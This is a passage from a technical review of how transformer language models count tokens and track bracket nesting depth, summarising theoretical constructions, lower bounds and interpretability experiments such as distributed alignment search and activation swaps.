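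The trained networks largely followed this pattern. Behrens and colleagues found a network with a beginning token and two hidden neurons that reached 99.9% accuracy. Its attention to the beginning token varied with how often the current letter occurred. When they fed the feed-forward part artificial mixtures with more or less of the beginning token's vector, the predicted count changed accordingly, largely regardless of which letters were in the mixture. Networks with softmax and no beginning token came close to perfect accuracy only when they had at least as many hidden neurons as letters. In those networks, the prediction depended mostly on the share of the current letter, as expected if the network keeps an inventory.

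It is less clear which strategy a network learns when it has the capacity for both. Behrens and colleagues searched the weights of such networks for signs of a stored alphabet and found faint ones, which may mean that the networks combine the two strategies.

Yehudai and colleagues independently found similar constructions. In their "histogram" solution, attention averages the tokens evenly and the feed-forward part looks up the right entry. In their "CountAttend" solution, the last token attends to its own copies. A positional mark on the last token replaces the beginning token. The marked token's share of the attention is $1/c$, which the feed-forward part must convert to the count $c$.

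Here the two papers seem to disagree about how many neurons are needed. Behrens and colleagues need one hidden neuron, while Yehudai and colleagues build a feed-forward part with four neurons for every possible count and argue that the number must grow in proportion to the sequence length $n$. Most of the difference comes from the form of the answer. The networks of Behrens and colleagues have a separate output for each possible count and pick the one with the highest score. Each score can be a straight-line function of the same neuron's value, and these lines can divide that value into as many ranges as there are outputs, so one neuron is enough. Yehudai and colleagues want the count as a single number, so the feed-forward part has to compute the curve $1/x$ out of straight pieces.

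The paper's lower bound also looks too high. The proof requires a new bend in the curve about every three counts, but an answer that only has to round to the right integer needs far fewer. Nine straight pieces that meet at the counts 4, 9, 16 and so on up to 81 can stay within half a unit of every count from 1 to 100. If this pattern continues, the number of pieces still grows with length, but only as $\sqrt{n}$, which is much slower than that bound implies.

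### How many dimensions a count needs

Inventory-based counting is simplest when every token in the vocabulary has its own dimension. Averaging the token vectors with equal weights then gives a histogram of the tokens divided by the sequence length, and no token affects another's entry. The embedding dimension $d$, which is the number of entries in each token's vector, must be at least as large as the vocabulary size $m$ for this to work. Language models have vocabularies much larger than their embedding dimension, so some of their token vectors must overlap.

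Yehudai and colleagues show that if the vocabulary is at least twice the embedding dimension $d$, some pair of token vectors must overlap by at least $1/\sqrt{2d-1}$, where 1 means they are identical. For $d = 64$ this is about 0.09. A hundred copies of one token would then change the reading for the other token by about 9, even if the other token never occurred. In a sequence of ten tokens, the same overlap changes the reading by less than 1, often too little to alter the rounded count.

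Sharper attention avoids most of this interference. If a matching token scores well above every other token, the exponential in softmax reduces the other tokens' weights to almost nothing. The gap between scores has to grow with $\log n$, because a longer sequence has more wrong tokens to suppress. Both groups show that with this method the embedding dimension only has to grow with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Behrens and colleagues trained networks with softmax that reached near-perfect accuracy with far fewer dimensions than tokens in the vocabulary. So $d = m$ is a threshold for one simple way of counting, and a transformer with fewer than $m$ dimensions can still count.

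The threshold matters more when the network has to keep many counts at once. Yehudai and colleagues consider the task of counting how often the most frequent token appears. In a one-layer transformer, information about the rest of the sequence reaches the last token only through $h$ heads, each of which outputs $d$ numbers of $p$ bits. Even deciding whether any token from the first half recurs in the second half takes about as many bits as there are different tokens, so $d \cdot h \cdot p$ must be at least proportional to the smaller of $m$ and $n$. The proof doesn't extend to deeper transformers, which can spread the computation over all their tokens.

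For deeper transformers they bound the error in another way. Take a sequence of $N$ copies of one token followed by a last token, whose occurrences the network must count. Replacing the $N$ copies with a token whose vector is very similar changes the correct count by $N$ but hardly changes the input. A network that can't stretch small differences enough must get one of the two wrong, by at least

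$$\frac{N}{2} - \frac{(H K_1 K_2)^L R}{m^{1/d} - 1} .$$

In this formula, $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ is the number of heads in each layer, and $R$ is the maximum length of a token vector. $K_1$ and $K_2$ bound how much the attention and feed-forward parts can stretch differences. The denominator arises because packing more vectors into $d$ dimensions forces the closest pair closer together.

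This crowding has little effect in practice. Two vectors of length at most $R$ are at most $2R$ apart, and the packing argument gives a tighter bound only if the vocabulary size $m$ exceeds $2^d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With 16 dimensions the vocabulary would need more than 65,536 tokens, and with 64 it would have to be larger than any real vocabulary. For realistic models, the formula therefore limits only length. A network with fixed weights can amplify differences only by a limited factor, so its errors must become large if the length $N$ is large enough.

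### Comparing counts without undoing the division

A comparison doesn't require the count itself. In *Counting Like Transformers*, Yang and Chiang (2024) study how much a transformer could do with comparisons alone, using a temporal counting logic, a formal language for statements about strings. Each statement is true or false at a given position and can refer only to that position and earlier ones. The expression $\#[\varphi]$ stands for the number of positions so far at which the statement $\varphi$ was true. Statements can add, subtract and compare such counts, and can appear inside other counts.

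For example, the following statement is true of strings in which no a comes after a b:

$$\#\big[\,a \wedge (\#[b] \ge 1)\,\big] = 0 .$$

The inner count is the number of b's so far. The outer count is the number of a's with at least one b before them, and it must be zero. The string "aba" fails the test at its last token.

| Token | a | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| b's so far | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| An a with a b before it? | no | no | yes |
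| Such a's so far | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Yang and Chiang prove that they can translate every statement in this logic into the weights of a transformer with softmax attention. The transformer needs a causal mask and a beginning token but no positional encodings. Each level of nesting takes one layer, so the example above takes two.

Within a layer, attention is even. At position $i$ there are $i+1$ tokens including the beginning token, so a count $C$ arrives as $C/(i+1)$. The beginning token supplies $1/(i+1)$ separately. To test whether $C_1 \le C_2$, the feed-forward part computes

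$$\frac{C_2 - C_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}}{i+1} .$$

Counts are whole numbers, so this is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}/(i+1)$ if the statement is true and at most $-\tfrac{1}{2}/(i+1)$ if it is false. The feed-forward part then clips this to the range between those two values. The result has the right sign but becomes tiny at late positions.

Normalization solves that problem by rescaling every entry in the token's vector, all of which have the same magnitude after the cut-off, to exactly $+1$ or $-1$. The next layer therefore receives a clear yes or no at every position, however long the string. This also turns the counts into $+1$ or $-1$, but the construction no longer needs them. With brackets instead of letters, the difference between the two shares is the bracket depth divided by position, and comparisons of this kind are enough to recognize Dyck-1.

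Yang and Chiang suspect that the logic can't express Dyck-2, which depends on the order of the open brackets, or even whether a string contains two a's in a row. The construction also assumes exact arithmetic, because $1/(i+1)$ eventually becomes too small for any fixed number of bits. In the other direction, they prove that the logic can express everything computed by a transformer with fixed precision, a causal mask and no positional encodings.

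### What training finds

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training may not reach them. For example, Behrens and colleagues built by hand a network that uses extremely sharp attention to solve the histogram task with only four embedding dimensions. None of their trained networks reached a solution that small, perhaps because it requires such precise arithmetic.

Transformers can learn a general way of counting when attention can add. In *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers*, Ouellette, Pfister and Jud (2023) trained one-layer transformers on grids of coloured cells. For each cell, the network had to give the number of cells with the same colour, or zero if the cell had the background colour. The training grids were at most 6×6, and the table shows accuracy on grids of that size and on larger ones.

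| Network | 6×6 | 10×10 | 12×12 | 20×20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer layer | 32.48% | 25.39% | 27.37% | 30.76% |
| Without softmax or layer normalization | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without softmax, normalization restored in the attention part | 99.97% | 80.86% | 45.99% | 33.79% |
| Without softmax, normalization restored in the feed-forward part | 97.49% | 40.52% | 27.98% | 34.11% |

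The network without either operation was still perfect on 100×100 grids. It counted by having each cell give an attention weight of about 0.23 to every cell of its own colour and almost none to the others. Three matching cells therefore contributed about 0.69 and six about 1.38, so the next layer only had to multiply by a constant to get the count. With softmax, the weights on the matching cells would have summed to one in both cases.

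The last two rows are good evidence about layer normalization, because those networks differ from the perfect one only in where they normalize. They learned the training sizes well but failed on larger grids, so they had apparently fitted the range of counts seen in training. The evidence about softmax is weaker, because Ouellette and colleagues never removed softmax alone. The standard layer also had a larger, nonlinear feed-forward part, whereas the other three used a single linear layer. Normalization does harm here but is essential in Yang and Chiang's construction. This is because Ouellette and colleagues wanted the count as an output, and normalization removes size, while Yang and Chiang needed only the sign of a comparison.

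Standard transformers learn to count within limits. Yehudai and colleagues trained small ones with 16, 32 or 64 embedding dimensions on sequences of 50 to 200 tokens. With small vocabularies, the networks counted much better than a baseline that always guesses the average count. Their error rose with vocabulary size until it matched the baseline's. More embedding dimensions delayed this, and so did more layers and heads. Yehudai and colleagues describe a sharp transition at $d = m$, where the embedding dimension equals the vocabulary size, but they also report that performance declined steadily, which fits gradually increasing interference better than a hard limit. Each network trained for only 3,000 steps, so longer training might have prevented some of the failures.

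They also trained networks on sequences of 50 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 400. The error increased sharply as soon as the test sequences passed 50 tokens. The networks used learned positional encodings, with a separate vector for each position, so the vectors for positions beyond 50 had never been trained. That alone could have caused the errors, so the result doesn't show that the networks failed to learn a general method.

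In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024), Chang and Bisk trained several types of network to count and tested them on counts beyond the training range. They chose the tasks so that a network wouldn't fail merely because a position or number word was new to it. Traditional recurrent networks continued the count easily. Transformers did so only with suitable positional encodings, even though a causal mask and a beginning token are enough in principle to determine the count. Newer recurrent designs, which give up some step-by-step updating so that they can train in parallel, mostly did worse than the older ones.

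## Does a transformer carry a running total or recount at every token?

Grant and colleagues made the most direct comparison of how transformers and recurrent networks keep count as a sequence grows. They trained GRUs, LSTMs and small transformers on the same task, then tried to change the count inside each of them.

In this task, the network receives 1 to 20 demonstration tokens followed by a trigger, and must then produce the same number of response tokens. Grant and colleagues left the numbers 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of the training data to check that the networks could handle new ones. The main version of the task has three interchangeable demonstration tokens and a separate response token. In the same-token version, one token serves as both demonstration and response, so the token alone doesn't indicate whether to count up or down.

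At least three simple programs solve this task. The up-down program keeps one running count, adds 1 for each demonstration, subtracts 1 for each response and stops when the count returns to zero. The up-up program keeps separate running counts of demonstrations and responses and stops when they are equal. The context-summing program recomputes its total at every token instead of storing a count. It gives each demonstration in the whole sequence a value of +1 and each response a value of −1, then adds them up.

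### Matching a network to a program

Grant and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find out which program a network resembles. DAS is based on the assumption that a variable such as the count occupies certain directions in the network's state $h$, which need not line up with single neurons. It rotates the state with an orthogonal matrix $Q$, giving $z = Qh$, and reserves a block of the entries of $z$ for the count.

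Take a target sequence with three demonstrations, a trigger and one response. Its up-down count is 2, so two more responses should follow. A source sequence with two demonstrations, a trigger and one response has a count of 1. DAS runs the network on both sequences, rotates both states, copies the reserved entries from the source to the target and rotates the result back:

$$h^{v} = Q^{-1}\big((1 - D)\,Q h^{\text{target}} + D\,Q h^{\text{source}}\big).$$

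The diagonal matrix $D$ has ones at the reserved entries and zeros elsewhere. The network then continues the target sequence from $h^v$. If the reserved entries hold the count, the network should produce one more response instead of two.

An arbitrary rotation would not have this effect, so gradient descent adjusts $Q$, with the network's weights fixed, until the continuations match what the program would do after the same swap. Grant and colleagues trained each rotation on 10,000 swaps and tested it on 1,000 others. The score is the share of test trials in which the network gets every predictable token right.

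### Along a line and back

The table gives the scores for the recurrent networks. The first two columns of scores use a rotation. The last two allow any invertible linear map, which can also stretch the state and tilt its axes towards each other.

| Network and variable | Main task, rotation | Same token, rotation | Main task, linear map | Same token, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, up-down count | 0.946 | 0.370 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
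| GRU, up-up demonstration count | 0.481 | 0.250 | 0.917 | 0.974 |
| LSTM, up-down count | 0.993 | 0.958 | 0.993 | 0.992 |
| LSTM, up-up demonstration count | 0.542 | 0.860 | 0.985 | 0.985 |

On the main task, the GRUs and LSTMs both fit the up-down program well and the up-up program badly. In the first two principal components of a GRU's states, each demonstration moves the state one step along a line, the trigger moves it to a parallel line, and each response moves it one step back. Swaps using a linear map still succeeded in 94% of trials for the GRUs and 92% for the LSTMs when only one dimension was reserved for the count.

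The same-token version fits less well, though mainly in the GRUs. In the GRU that Grant and colleagues plotted, the trigger returns the state to the start of the parallel line, and the responses then move it forward again at a rate that depends on the number of demonstrations. This is a little like a progress bar that advances with each response by a fifth after five demonstrations and by a tenth after ten. They wrote a program that works this way, but with a rotation it scored only 58.1%.

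With the linear maps, the up-down program does fit these GRUs, but the up-up program fits almost as well. The up-down count is the number of demonstrations minus the number of responses, so a linear map can compute one program's variables from the other's. A high score with a linear map therefore shows that researchers can find and control a count in the network, but it is weak evidence about which program the network follows.

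The counts are also less exact than a program's integers. Swaps failed more often when the numbers were large, and when the transplanted count was far from the original one. This may be partly because the network gets more training on small counts, since counting to 20 passes through all the smaller numbers. The swaps used to train the rotation also contained more small counts, so some of the errors may come from the measuring method rather than the network.

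### What happens in a two-layer transformer

The transformers in the main comparison had two layers with one attention head each, so information could move between tokens only twice. If one token passes a running count to the next, the count must be in the earlier token's vector after the first layer, because the second layer's attention is the last step that can move it to another token.

Grant and colleagues used transformers with rotary positional encodings and replaced that entire vector at a response token with one from a different sequence. In a recurrent network, this would change everything that follows. In the transformers, the later tokens still matched the original sequence in 96.4% of trials. A variable-length version of the task scatters "void" tokens, which the network must ignore, among the demonstrations, so that a token's position no longer reveals the count. On that version,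 the later tokens matched in 94.9% of trials.

Grant and colleagues then tested the context-summing program by swapping the values of single tokens. Suppose a sequence has three demonstrations, and a swap gives one of them the value of a response. The sum falls from 3 to 1, so the network should produce one response instead of three. These swaps scored 0.800 on the main task, while the up-down count scored only about 0.13. On the variable-length version, the swaps scored 0.935 according to the paper's text, but its results table lists that figure under the same-token task.

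The gap between 0.800 and 0.935 suggests that the networks use position when they can. On the main task, a network could find the right stopping point from the positions of the trigger and the current token, without adding anything up. Response tokens on that task also attended surprisingly little to earlier responses, which fits this explanation.

The sum is easiest to see in a simplified network with one layer and no positional encodings. For a response token, the head's output is

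$$\frac{\sum_i s_i v_i}{\sum_i s_i},$$

where $v_i$ is the value vector of token $i$ and $s_i$ is the exponential of its attention score. Without positional encodings, every demonstration contributes the same $s_i v_i$, and so does every response. If the two kinds get equal weight and opposite values, three demonstrations and one response give $(3 - 1)/4 = 1/2$. The output reaches zero when the numbers match, and dividing by the total weight doesn't move that zero. Grant and colleagues added one extra response term to both sums, as though the sequence contained another response. Interventions of this kind moved the point at which the network stopped, with 100% accuracy.

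Together these results are good evidence that the small transformers recount. The evidence is not quite complete, because the full-vector replacements covered only response tokens. The trigger token could still collect the number of demonstrations in the first layer and make it available to every response token in the second. The replacements cannot detect a total stored this way, although no response token would be passing a count to the next.

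### One step per layer

Grant and colleagues also argue that these two-layer transformers could not have carried a running count, because each update takes another layer. They write the carried state as $s_i = g(s_{i-1}, x_i)$, where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $g$ is the update rule, and prove by induction that position $t$ has its state only after $t$ layers. A sequence with 20 demonstrations and 20 responses would therefore need about 40 layers.

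The argument is correct for a count that advances one token at a time, but it depends mainly on the assumption that a token can compute its state only from the finished state of the token just before it. Attention doesn't have this restriction. A head that attends evenly to all earlier tokens and to a beginning token can give every position a scaled version of its running total in one layer. The proof therefore rules out step-by-step carrying in a shallow transformer, but not storing a total.

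A transformer can also build its total in stages, so that later tokens reuse the partial sums of earlier ones. Addition is associative, which means that $(a + b) + (c + d)$ equals $((a + b) + c) + d$, so neighbouring tokens can be combined first and the results combined afterwards. If $h_{t,0}$ is the contribution of token $t$, each layer can compute

$$h_{t,l} = h_{t,\,l-1} + h_{t - 2^{l-1},\,l-1},$$

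with zero for positions before the start of the sequence. The next table follows this calculation through four demonstrations and four responses.

| Token | D | D | D | D | R | R | R | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own contribution | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| After layer 1 (last 2 tokens) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| After layer 2 (last 4 tokens) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
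| After layer 3 (last 8 tokens) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

An associative scan falls between carrying a running total and recounting at every token. It gives all eight tokens in a sequence the correct count in three layers, where step-by-step carrying would need about eight. For 100 tokens, the scan needs seven layers and carrying needs about 100. In the eight-token case, the last token reads a partial sum from one token back in the first layer, two tokens back in the second and four tokens back in the third. It never reads the finished state of the token just before it, so replacing that state would have no effect on its count, even though the network relies on stored sums.

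### What trained transformers do with long chains of updates

Language models do learn scans of this kind. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia transformers to follow a row of three or five objects through 100 rearrangements and predict the order after each one. This is harder than counting because the order of the updates matters. With three objects, swapping the first two and then the last two gives a different result from swapping the last two first, so a simple sum won't work. But rearrangements are associative, so a network can combine neighbouring ones before it has computed the result of the earlier ones.

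To locate the information, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement in a sequence and let the model run. Then, one layer at a time, they restored the original vectors for all tokens from the start up to some point and checked whether the original answer came back. If the model worked one step at a time, the stretch they had to restore would grow by one token per layer. In a scan, it would double with each layer, as it did in the trained models. Consistent with this, probes could read the final order of exponentially longer sequences from deeper layers. They found no evidence of step-by-step simulation in any of the models.

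Some of the models combined the scan with a shortcut. Every rearrangement is even or odd, depending on how many swaps of two objects it takes, and the parity of the result depends only on how many odd rearrangements there have been. Finding the parity is therefore a counting problem, which these models solved in a few layers by looking back at the relevant tokens. Early attention heads singled out the odd rearrangements, and the parity was available before the full order. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. Models that relied only on the scan tended to work on longer sequences, but all of them failed abruptly beyond a certain length, usually close to the length they had trained on.

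Li and colleagues caution that any model using a scan would show the patterns they found, but that the patterns don't prove a model is using one. Their experiments also don't show whether a model would use a scan for a plain count, which it can get from a single weighted average. Grant and colleagues' networks can't be using a scan over pairs, because two layers of it would cover only four tokens.

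### Is there a counter inside large language models?

Large models have enough layers to carry a small count. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, report an internal counter that changes with each item in a list and is strongest at the last item. They find small counts in the lower layers and larger ones in the higher layers. A count that advances one token per layer would produce this pattern, but so would a scan. The largest available count would grow by a fixed amount with each layer in the first case and double in the second.

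In a later paper from the same group, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) attribute language models' errors on long lists to limited depth. They gave models lists such as "apple, apple, apple" and asked for the number of items. Among three open models, accuracy on lists of 21 to 30 items was 13% for Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers), 49% for Llama3-8B (32 layers) and 70% for Gemma3-27B (62 layers).

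The deeper models did better, but they also differ in size and training. At one item per layer, Gemma's 62 layers should be enough to count 50 items, yet it got none of the lists with 41 to 50 items right. Training mattered at least as much in another comparison, where Qwen2.5-7B was correct on 38% of lists with 11 to 20 items and a mathematics-trained model of the same family and size was correct on 95%. Depth may limit how high a model can count, but something else seems to cause many of the errors well below that limit. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) attributes failures on a similar task to routing, which is how information moves through the network to the output.

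### Carrying a count through written text

A transformer can avoid the depth limit by writing its count out, because a number computed in the last layer then returns to the first layer as text. If the model writes "1, 2, 3" as it goes through a list, it only has to read the previous number and add one. Each written token allows another full pass through the layers, so the number of passes can grow with the list. Grant and colleagues expect recurrent networks to gain less from written reasoning, because they already carry a state.

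*Counting on Thinking* (2026) proposes a test of whether written reasoning builds a count that direct answers lack. A model receives letters one at a time and has to count them. An exact counter gives every letter the same weight in the answer, so unequal weights show that the model isn't counting exactly.

Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues divided the list into groups with vertical bars and asked their models for the count of each group and then the sum, instead of asking them to number every item. Each group had 6 to 9 items for the open models and 15 to 25 for the commercial ones. The table shows the share of correct totals with and without the bars and the written steps.

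| List and answer | Qwen2.5-7B, 31–40 items | GPT-4o, 91–100 items | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 91–100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided, total only | 6% | 24% | 20% |
| Undivided, "step by step" | 3% | 26% | 60% |
| Divided, total only | 5% | 11% | 79% |
| Divided, with group counts written out | 38% | 86% | 91% |

Qwen and GPT-4o gained little from the bars or the instruction to work step by step unless they had both. One likely reason is that a model has trouble finding its place in a list of identical items. Gemini gained from each separately, perhaps because it is a reasoning model and may have worked through the list even when asked only for the total.

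Qwen2.5-7B's internal count restarts at each bar dividing a list. Hasani and colleagues showed this by moving a single token's vector into an otherwise empty counting prompt and checking which number the model produced. With the vector from a group's last item or comma, the model produced that group's size. The restarts also explain many wrong answers on divided lists when the model doesn't write out steps, since 43.6% of Llama's wrong answers on lists of 11 to 30 items exactly equaled the size of the largest group.

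When the model writes a group's count, it attends mostly to the end of that group, and when it writes the total, it attends to the counts it has already written. To confirm that the total depends on those counts, Hasani and colleagues swapped activations around the second count between two answers, one with group counts of 7, 4 and 8 (total 19) and the other with 5, 6 and 3 (total 14). The model's totals moved towards 21 and 12, the correct sums if the second counts are exchanged. The text still showed the old counts, so the model was using the vectors it had computed while writing those counts.

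In this procedure, the model adds up all the written counts at the end instead of carrying a running total from group to group. Most of the remaining errors came from counting within the groups. GPT-4o, for example, always added its written counts correctly, but it got all the group counts right in only 89% of cases.

### Moving the model's place in a list

Going through items one by one comes closer to carrying a running total. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, hid up to 20 short records in long passages of unrelated text and asked models how many there were. In passages of about 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of direct answers across 12 comparisons fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. Written reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, but it still failed more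 often in longer passages. Small errors also add up, so a model with a 2% chance of missing each record finds all twenty only about two-thirds of the time.

When Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B answer directly, some of their attention heads spread their attention over all the records. Switching off 32 such heads in Qwen changed its answers by 54.5% of the true count on average, against 4.0% for randomly chosen heads in the same layers. Switching off six in Gemma changed its answers by 24.7%, against 6.0% for random heads. This looks like a recount at the moment of answering. A probe could also recover the running count from the vector at the end of each record, but the vectors for neighbouring numbers overlapped heavily, and pushing a vector along the probe's direction didn't reliably change the answer.

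When the models reason in writing, they go through the passage record by record, and certain heads attend to whichever record comes next. Shan and colleagues switched these heads off partway through the list. The rate of failure to name the next record then rose by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and 6.7 points when they switched off random heads.

Shan and colleagues also performed a swap much like the one Grant and colleagues used on small transformers, but with the opposite result. In unnumbered lists, they copied the model's activations from one entry onto the entry before it. If the model had just written record 5, for instance, it received the activations from record 6. A model that relied only on the text would continue with record 6, while one that relied on the copied activations should skip to record 7. Qwen made this jump in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma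 in 21 of 30. When Shan and colleagues gave each entry its own activations back, Qwen made the jump in 0 trials and Gemma in 2.

The models carry something from one entry to the next, but it may not be a number. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the copied activations contain information about the record as well as the count. The model could be finding the record that follows a particular city in the passage, without tracking that this city was the sixth. After almost every successful jump, the model went on to the correct following record, but it could have worked from the new record it had already written in its list. A clearer test would transplant a vector with the same city but a different count.

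Models can learn this way of counting from examples alone. Shan and colleagues trained two identical four-layer transformers to count certain characters in scrambled Shakespeare, with one to ten occurrences in each text. The one that first listed the characters it found, without numbering them, reached 95% accuracy, while the one that had to answer immediately stayed at 21%.

For the final answer, the pretrained models rely mainly on the list they have written rather than on the passage. Zeroing the activations of the original records at that point left accuracy at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma, while zeroing those of the list reduced it to 1% and 15%. The second test removed the whole list at once, so it doesn't show whether the models read a running count from the last entry or recount the entries.

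## How do transformers track how deeply brackets are nested?

A network that reads brackets usually has to predict which brackets may come next, not output their depth, so depth matters only as far as it helps with that prediction. In Dyck-1, which has one type of bracket, a string is correct if its depth never drops below zero and ends at zero. With $k$ types (Dyck-$k$), each closing bracket must also match the most recent bracket still open, called the top of the stack.

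The depth-bounded language Dyck-$(k, D)$ contains only the Dyck-$k$ strings whose depth never exceeds $D$. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) argue in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* that it is a better model than Dyck-$k$ of natural language, where people rarely nest clauses more than three deep.

### Scaled depth

An attention head can compute a scaled version of the depth by attending evenly to all brackets so far, with a value of +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. These values add up to the depth $d_i$ at position $i$, but the head averages them, so its output is the scaled depth $d_i/i$. The table shows this for the string "(()(".

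| Token | ( | ( | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Scaled depth | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Scaled depth depends on position as well as depth. A depth of 1 gives the value 1 at the first position and 1/3 at the third, while the value 1 stands for a depth of 1 at the first position and 2 at the second. To recover the depth, the network also needs $1/i$, which a beginning token can supply. Even without $1/i$, zero means that every bracket so far has been closed, and a negative value means that a closing bracket came too early.

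These two facts are enough to solve Dyck-1, as in Yang and Chiang's construction. Yao and colleagues cite a proof by Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) that softmax attention with a causal mask and no positional encodings can solve Dyck-1 but not Dyck-2.

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined a small transformer trained to process a whole string of round brackets at once and classify it as balanced or not. In Redwood's explanation, an early head computes, for each position, the share of opening brackets from there to the end of the string. The network then applies two tests. The share at the first position must be exactly one half, which means the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. No position may have a share above one half, which ensures that every closing bracket has an earlier opening bracket to match. The string "())(" passes the first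 test because it has two of each bracket, but fails the second at its last bracket, where the share is 1.

Neither of the two tests in this explanation requires the depth as a number. Redwood checked the explanation with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is complete, the network should perform as well as before. The network kept most of its performance but not all, so the explanation describes it well but doesn't account for everything it does.

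### Finding the matching bracket

With several bracket types, the network must find the bracket at the top of the stack and read its type. Yao and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that uses depth to find it. The first layer computes the scaled depth with even attention, as above. Its feed-forward part also receives $1/i$, from another head or from the positional encoding, and uses it to form a second number, $(D + 2 - d_i)/i$. Layer normalization then scales the pair to a fixed length:

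$$\left(\frac{d_i}{i},\ \frac{D+2-d_i}{i}\right) \longrightarrow \frac{(d_i,\ D+2-d_i)}{\sqrt{d_i^2 + (D+2-d_i)^2}} .$$

Both numbers contain the factor $1/i$, so the scaling removes it and the result depends only on the depth. The next table shows the calculation for "(()(" with a maximum depth of 3.

| Token | ( | ( | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Before normalization | (1, 4) | (1, 1.5) | (0.33, 1.33) | (0.5, 0.75) |
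| After normalization | (0.24, 0.97) | (0.55, 0.83) | (0.24, 0.97) | (0.55, 0.83) |

This depth is a recomputed count, represented on an arc of a circle. Without the factor $1/i$, the pairs $(d, D+2-d)$ would lie on a straight line, but normalization moves them onto the arc. With $D = 3$, the depths 0, 1, 2 and 3 are at angles of about 0, 14, 34 and 56 degrees.

On the arc, attention can compare depths. Write $\mathbf{d}_i$ for the depth vector of token $i$. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the depths are equal and less than $1 - 1/(10D^2)$ if they differ. The second layer's head scores token $j$ as

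$$s_{ij} = 20D^2\, \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j + \frac{j}{n} + 2\,o_j ,$$

where $n$ is the length of the string and $o_j$ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. The first term favours tokens at the same depth. The second favours later tokens, and the third opening brackets. Together they pick out the latest opening bracket at the current depth, which is always the top of the stack. If a later bracket had opened at that depth, the earlier one must already have been closed.

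Take the string "({}(", which has the same depths as before but two bracket types. These are the scores when the head looks back from the third and fourth tokens:

| Token scored | ( | { | } | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the third token | 182.25 | 172.01 | 180.75 | hidden |
| From the fourth token | 171.76 | 182.50 | 170.26 | 183.00 |

From the third token, the first round bracket has the highest score, so the only legal closing bracket is a round one. From the fourth token, the curly bracket and the last round bracket are both openings at depth 2, and the later one scores half a point higher. The feed-forward part then allows a closing bracket that matches the highest-scoring opening bracket, and any opening bracket if the depth is still below the maximum. At depth zero, the head attends to the start token, so the string may end.

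The construction assumes that this head attends only to the token with the highest score. Softmax would instead give the last bracket about 62% of the attention and the curly bracket nearly all the rest. To concentrate the attention on one token, the network has to multiply the scores by a large factor. This factor must grow with the length of the string, because the term $j/n$ separates neighbouring candidates by less in longer strings.

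### Why it helps to limit the depth

An earlier paper, *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019), had cast doubt on whether transformers could handle brackets at all. It proved one limit for hard attention, where each head takes all its information from one token, and another for softmax attention. Both limits apply to transformers whose size stays fixed while the input grows.

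Transformers with hard attention can't recognize even Dyck-1. The proof makes the first fifth of a long string all opening brackets and the last fifth all closing ones, then fixes a few more brackets so that every head attends to them. The network's answer then depends on only a small number of the remaining brackets, however long the string is. Changing the others can make the string balanced or unbalanced without affecting the answer. A hard-attention network can't average over the brackets, so it can't compute scaled depth.

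For softmax attention, Hahn shows that changing one token in an input of $n$ tokens alters the final vector by an amount proportional to at most $1/n$. But in Dyck-2, changing the bracket at the top of the stack from round to curly also changes which closing bracket is legal, even when thousands of matched brackets separate the two. The network's predictions for two such strings become almost identical, so on long strings it can't predict the bracket type much better than chance, as measured by the probability it assigns to the right answer. This limits the network's confidence, but a tiny difference in probability could still make every prediction correct. Hahn notes that ruling this out would solve a major open problem in complexity theory.

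Yao and colleagues get around the second limit with layer normalization. Hahn's argument requires that the rest of the network amplify differences by no more than a constant factor, but normalization can amplify them by a factor that grows with $n$, which cancels the $1/n$. Their construction can be extended to unlimited depth, so softmax attention doesn't strictly need a bound, but having one makes the task much easier. With a maximum of $D$, the depth vectors stay a fixed distance apart however long the string is. Without a maximum, the gap between neighbouring dot products shrinks in proportion to $1/n^2$, and the network also needs the string's length as an input. Yao and colleagues doubt that training would find the unbounded version.

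Transformers with hard attention can track nesting only if its depth is bounded. For a maximum depth of $D$, Yao and colleagues give a second construction with $D + 1$ layers, which matches brackets instead of counting them. In each layer, every token attends to the nearest unmatched token on either side and cancels with it if the two form a pair. In "({})", the curly brackets cancel in the first layer and the round ones in the second. A last layer checks that no unmatched brackets remain. Deeper nesting requires more layers because each layer removes only the innermost remaining pairs.

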